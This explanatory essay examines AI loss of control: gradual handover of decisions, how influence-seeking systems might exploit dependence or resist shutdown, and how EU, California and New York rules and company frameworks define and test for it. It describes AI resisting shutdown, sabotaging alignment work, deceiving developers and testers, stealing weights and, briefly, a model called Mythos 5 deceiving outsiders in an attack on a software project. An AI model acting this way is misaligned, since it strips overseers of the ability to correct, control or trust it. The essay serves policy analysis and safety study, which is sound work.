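Suppose an adviser gives a minister 200 recommendations a year, and two of them are badly wrong. If the minister carefully checks half of the 200, they will catch about one bad recommendation a year. After years of good advice, the minister checks only one in 20 and catches about one bad recommendation every ten years. The adviser is no worse than before and never tried to gain influence, but nearly twice as many of its mistakes now become policy.

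But people can rely on advice and still keep control. A patient, for example, can decide whether to have an operation without supervising the surgeon. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a framework for how people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Davidson goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned, more competent AI could be a grave mistake. The important question is whether people could still take back the decisions they delegate.

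Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In it, AI companies find that customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones, and stop offering systems that tell people they are losing control. Countries adopt ideologies that justify the race, and people who raise the alarm look like political opponents. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large changes were unlikely.

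### How a handover could help a power-seeking system

In the second half of his 2019 account, Christiano explains how a gradual loss of control could lead to a sudden one. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence. At first they would gain it by being useful and looking harmless, and people would give them more work for the same reasons they would give it to systems without that aim. The danger would come when society depended on automated systems so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together.

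A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then give the influence-seeking systems their opportunity. People might also lose control without any visible disaster. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order, find that nobody carries it out, and then discover that their emergency response depends on the same automated systems.

Delegation could make trying to take control worthwhile for an AI system even if its goal and abilities hadn't changed. For example, if a system runs a power grid that people can still run by hand, resisting shutdown might be too likely to fail to justify risking a penalty, but it might be worth the risk once the last trained engineer has retired.

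The two routes could also combine in the other direction, because misaligned advisers might encourage people to delegate more. Davidson suspects that a long handover to mildly misaligned AI would be unstable, because companies would ask millions of AI systems to improve alignment. Systems that were aligned well enough would help fix the problem, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, which would bring back the danger of power-seeking. He allows that mild misalignment could last if the systems neither sabotaged the work nor cared enough to do it well.

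Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with aligned AI, if alignment means roughly doing what developers want. But he and Davidson could both support keeping people able to do essential work without AI. If engineers could still run the grid by hand, a handover would be easier to reverse and a power-seeking system would be less likely to succeed.

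## What difference does the focus on power-seeking make to what developers and governments guard against?

Laws and company safety plans need narrower aims than keeping people able to work without AI, because they have to specify what developers must test for and report. Much of this depends on what counts as "loss of control" of an AI system. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the term now appears in California law, a European code of practice and some AI companies' safety policies. It doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

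### Official definitions

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could include a broken off-switch, even if the model worked against no one. But most of the causes the Code lists, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking, involve a model that resists people or acts without them.

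Developers who sign the code must always assess the risks of loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. They must consider other major accidents when they list possible risks, but can drop them if they conclude that the model doesn't pose them. Such a risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a blunder that older models could make just as easily might not count, however much damage it did.

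California's law, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a narrower test. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
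- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

If a model running the grid misread a sensor and caused a blackout that killed 200 people, the incident would seem to fall outside the definition, because a misreading is neither an attack nor an escape from control. The same blackout would qualify if the model caused it by locking its operators out. Developers might still have to report the accidental blackout to the state within 15 days as a "critical safety incident", a category that includes loss of control that causes death or injury. However, SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a fatal mistake by a model that was obeying its operators would count.

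Developers must also report some deception that hurts nobody. The rule applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The concern about AI systems working against people has its clearest practical effect here, because an attempt alone can be reportable. Mythos 5's attack on a software project probably wouldn't have to be reported, because the people it deceived were outsiders and nobody reported an injury.

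The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The original version was broader. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a safeguard failure could count as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm hadn't happened.

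The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, puts both unreliable AI and loss of control under "malfunctions". It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The definition doesn't mention resistance, but the discussion that follows covers only systems that actively undermine oversight. A footnote separates these from cases in which people lose control by relying on AI too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds of loss of control, as well as a gradual shift of economic, cultural and political influence to AI systems.

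| Text | Does the AI system have to work against people? | Where a severe accident fits |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | No, but most of the listed causes involve resistance or independent action | Developers must consider it but may rule it out |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not always, but it must evade control, attack, commit a listed crime or help with a weapon | Reportable if it counts as loss of control and injures someone |
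| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not by definition, but it does in the scenarios discussed | Under reliability |
| *Singapore Consensus* | No | Loss of control can be accidental |

### What companies track

AI companies' own categories focus more on models that act against people, or on abilities that would let them do so. In its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind covered deliberate misuse and, separately, models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It treated a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily as a warning sign. Its researchers set ordinary mistakes aside because they expected standard safety engineering to handle them.

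OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracked three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put abilities closer to power-seeking, such as autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, on a separate list for further research. To be tracked, a risk had to threaten thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. An agent that wiped one company's database would do far less damage than that.

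In a pilot report on sabotage risk published in October 2025, Anthropic examined whether Claude Opus 4, acting on misaligned goals, might take actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. In 2026, Anthropic reclassified recklessness as misalignment, which moved that kind of failure into the category that gets the most scrutiny.

### Precautions that serve both purposes

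Many precautions help against both accidents and power-seeking. If the grid system has no permission to operate a particular line, it can't burn the line out by mistake or use it as leverage. Being able to undo an action also limits the damage in both cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a system's access, its permissions and the importance of what it controls as major influences on how bad a loss of control could be.

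Records help engineers find the cause of an accident and help investigators learn whether a system hid something. Companies that sign the EU code must keep descriptions of a model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release. The code's examples of safety measures, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include giving access to a few vetted users first and expanding it gradually.

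The same precaution may need a different design for each danger, though. Suppose a purchasing agent can spend $50 a day or open free online accounts. Someone worried about accidents would look first at the spending, since a mistaken order wastes money and a spare account does little harm. Someone worried about power-seeking would look first at the accounts, because the agent can use them to get other things. Similarly, a backup the agent can reach may survive a careless mistake but not a deliberate attempt to destroy it.

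The EU code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so developers have to consider whether a model might try to steal its own weights. They must also leave a safety margin in case something circumvents, deactivates or subverts their safeguards.

### Where testing differs

To prevent accidents, engineers need to know how often a system fails in normal use and how it behaves in unusual conditions. Suppose they run the grid system through 3,000 simulated days without a failure. A system that failed on one day in a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower. A storm that comes once in ten years might not appear in those 3,000 days, so they should simulate storms like that on purpose.

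These calculations provide little information if the system can distinguish the simulation from the real grid. So under the EU code, developers should test a model in conditions that match those in which people will use it, and minimize the risk that it deceives them during tests.

Methods from accident research can still help with a system that might resist. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts a safety-engineering method for finding how a controller can lose control of a process. But the paper deals with a simple arrangement in normal operation and doesn't fully cover groups of AI agents or systems that modify their own training, which are among the cases that most worry people who focus on power-seeking.

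### Comparing expected losses

Limited budgets force a choice between preventing accidents and preventing a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems cause a thousand accidents a year at $1 million each, and that each year there is also a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected yearly loss is $1 billion from accidents and $10 billion from the catastrophe (its cost multiplied by its probability).

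The ranking depends on the small probability:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected yearly loss from it | Compared with accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 billion | 100 times as large |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | 10 times as large |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | Equal |
| 0.001% | $100 million | One tenth as large |

A tenfold error in the probability would remove the difference in the original example, and a larger one would reverse the ranking. People can count accidents, but they estimate the chance of a catastrophe mostly by judgment. When reviewers of Carlsmith's report estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070, Kokotajlo's estimate was more than three million times Thorstad's.

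Where a government should spend money depends on how much the spending would reduce the expected loss, not just on how large that loss is. Suppose $50 million could prevent half of the accidents, saving $500 million a year. If the same money reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.099%, it would save an expected $100 million, so the government should spend it on preventing accidents, at least if money is all that matters. If it could reduce the chance to 0.09%, the expected saving would be $1 billion, and preventing the catastrophe should come first.

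The $10 trillion figure also leaves out the losses that would keep accumulating if people could never recover from the catastrophe. If they lost $10 trillion every year for 50 years, the total would be $500 trillion, and a 0.1% chance of that would be an expected loss of $500 billion. Even this doesn't count the deaths or the generations who might never live.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plans on whether control would be extremely costly or impossible to regain. A calculation in dollars works reasonably well when recovery is costly. When recovery is impossible, the result depends mainly on how much someone values a future that people no longer direct.

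### Complaints about the balance

One complaint is that attention to power-seeking draws effort away from people AI is already harming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links AI failures to medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. It also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. A thousand accidents costing $1 million each would do $1 billion of damage, but none would come close to California's threshold, which applies to a single incident.

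Critics could also point to a change in the EU code. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts included violations of fundamental rights among the identified systemic risks, and the final list leaves them out. Developers must still consider such violations, but they have more freedom to decide that a model doesn't pose that risk.

But people have other protections besides these texts. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, points out that most state AI laws and proposals in the United States deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that New York's law is unusual in targeting catastrophes. A law about catastrophes doesn't have to cover every harm. The complaint is stronger for a severe accident like the innocent blackout. Such an accident is too large for a consumer protection law to deal with properly, it may not fit the definition of catastrophic risk, and its victims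 could sue only after the damage was done.

The opposite complaint is that focusing on accidents leaves the worst case unguarded. Accidents produce angry customers and lawsuits, so companies have reasons to prevent them even without new rules. A system that is waiting for an opportunity to take power may produce no complaints, and if it succeeded, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Preparing for such a system could take years of work before anyone has clear evidence that the work is necessary.

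ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves, so a company can comply while promising little. Stricter rules would have their own drawbacks if the danger turned out to be remote. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting on limited evidence can produce ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting can leave society vulnerable.

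Wider reporting could partly address both complaints. If developers had to report serious safeguard failures before anyone got hurt, as New York's original law would have required in some cases, regulators would learn about accident-prone agents sooner. They would also learn when an agent had deliberately worked around a safeguard, though developers would still have little to report about a system skilled enough to hide its attempts.
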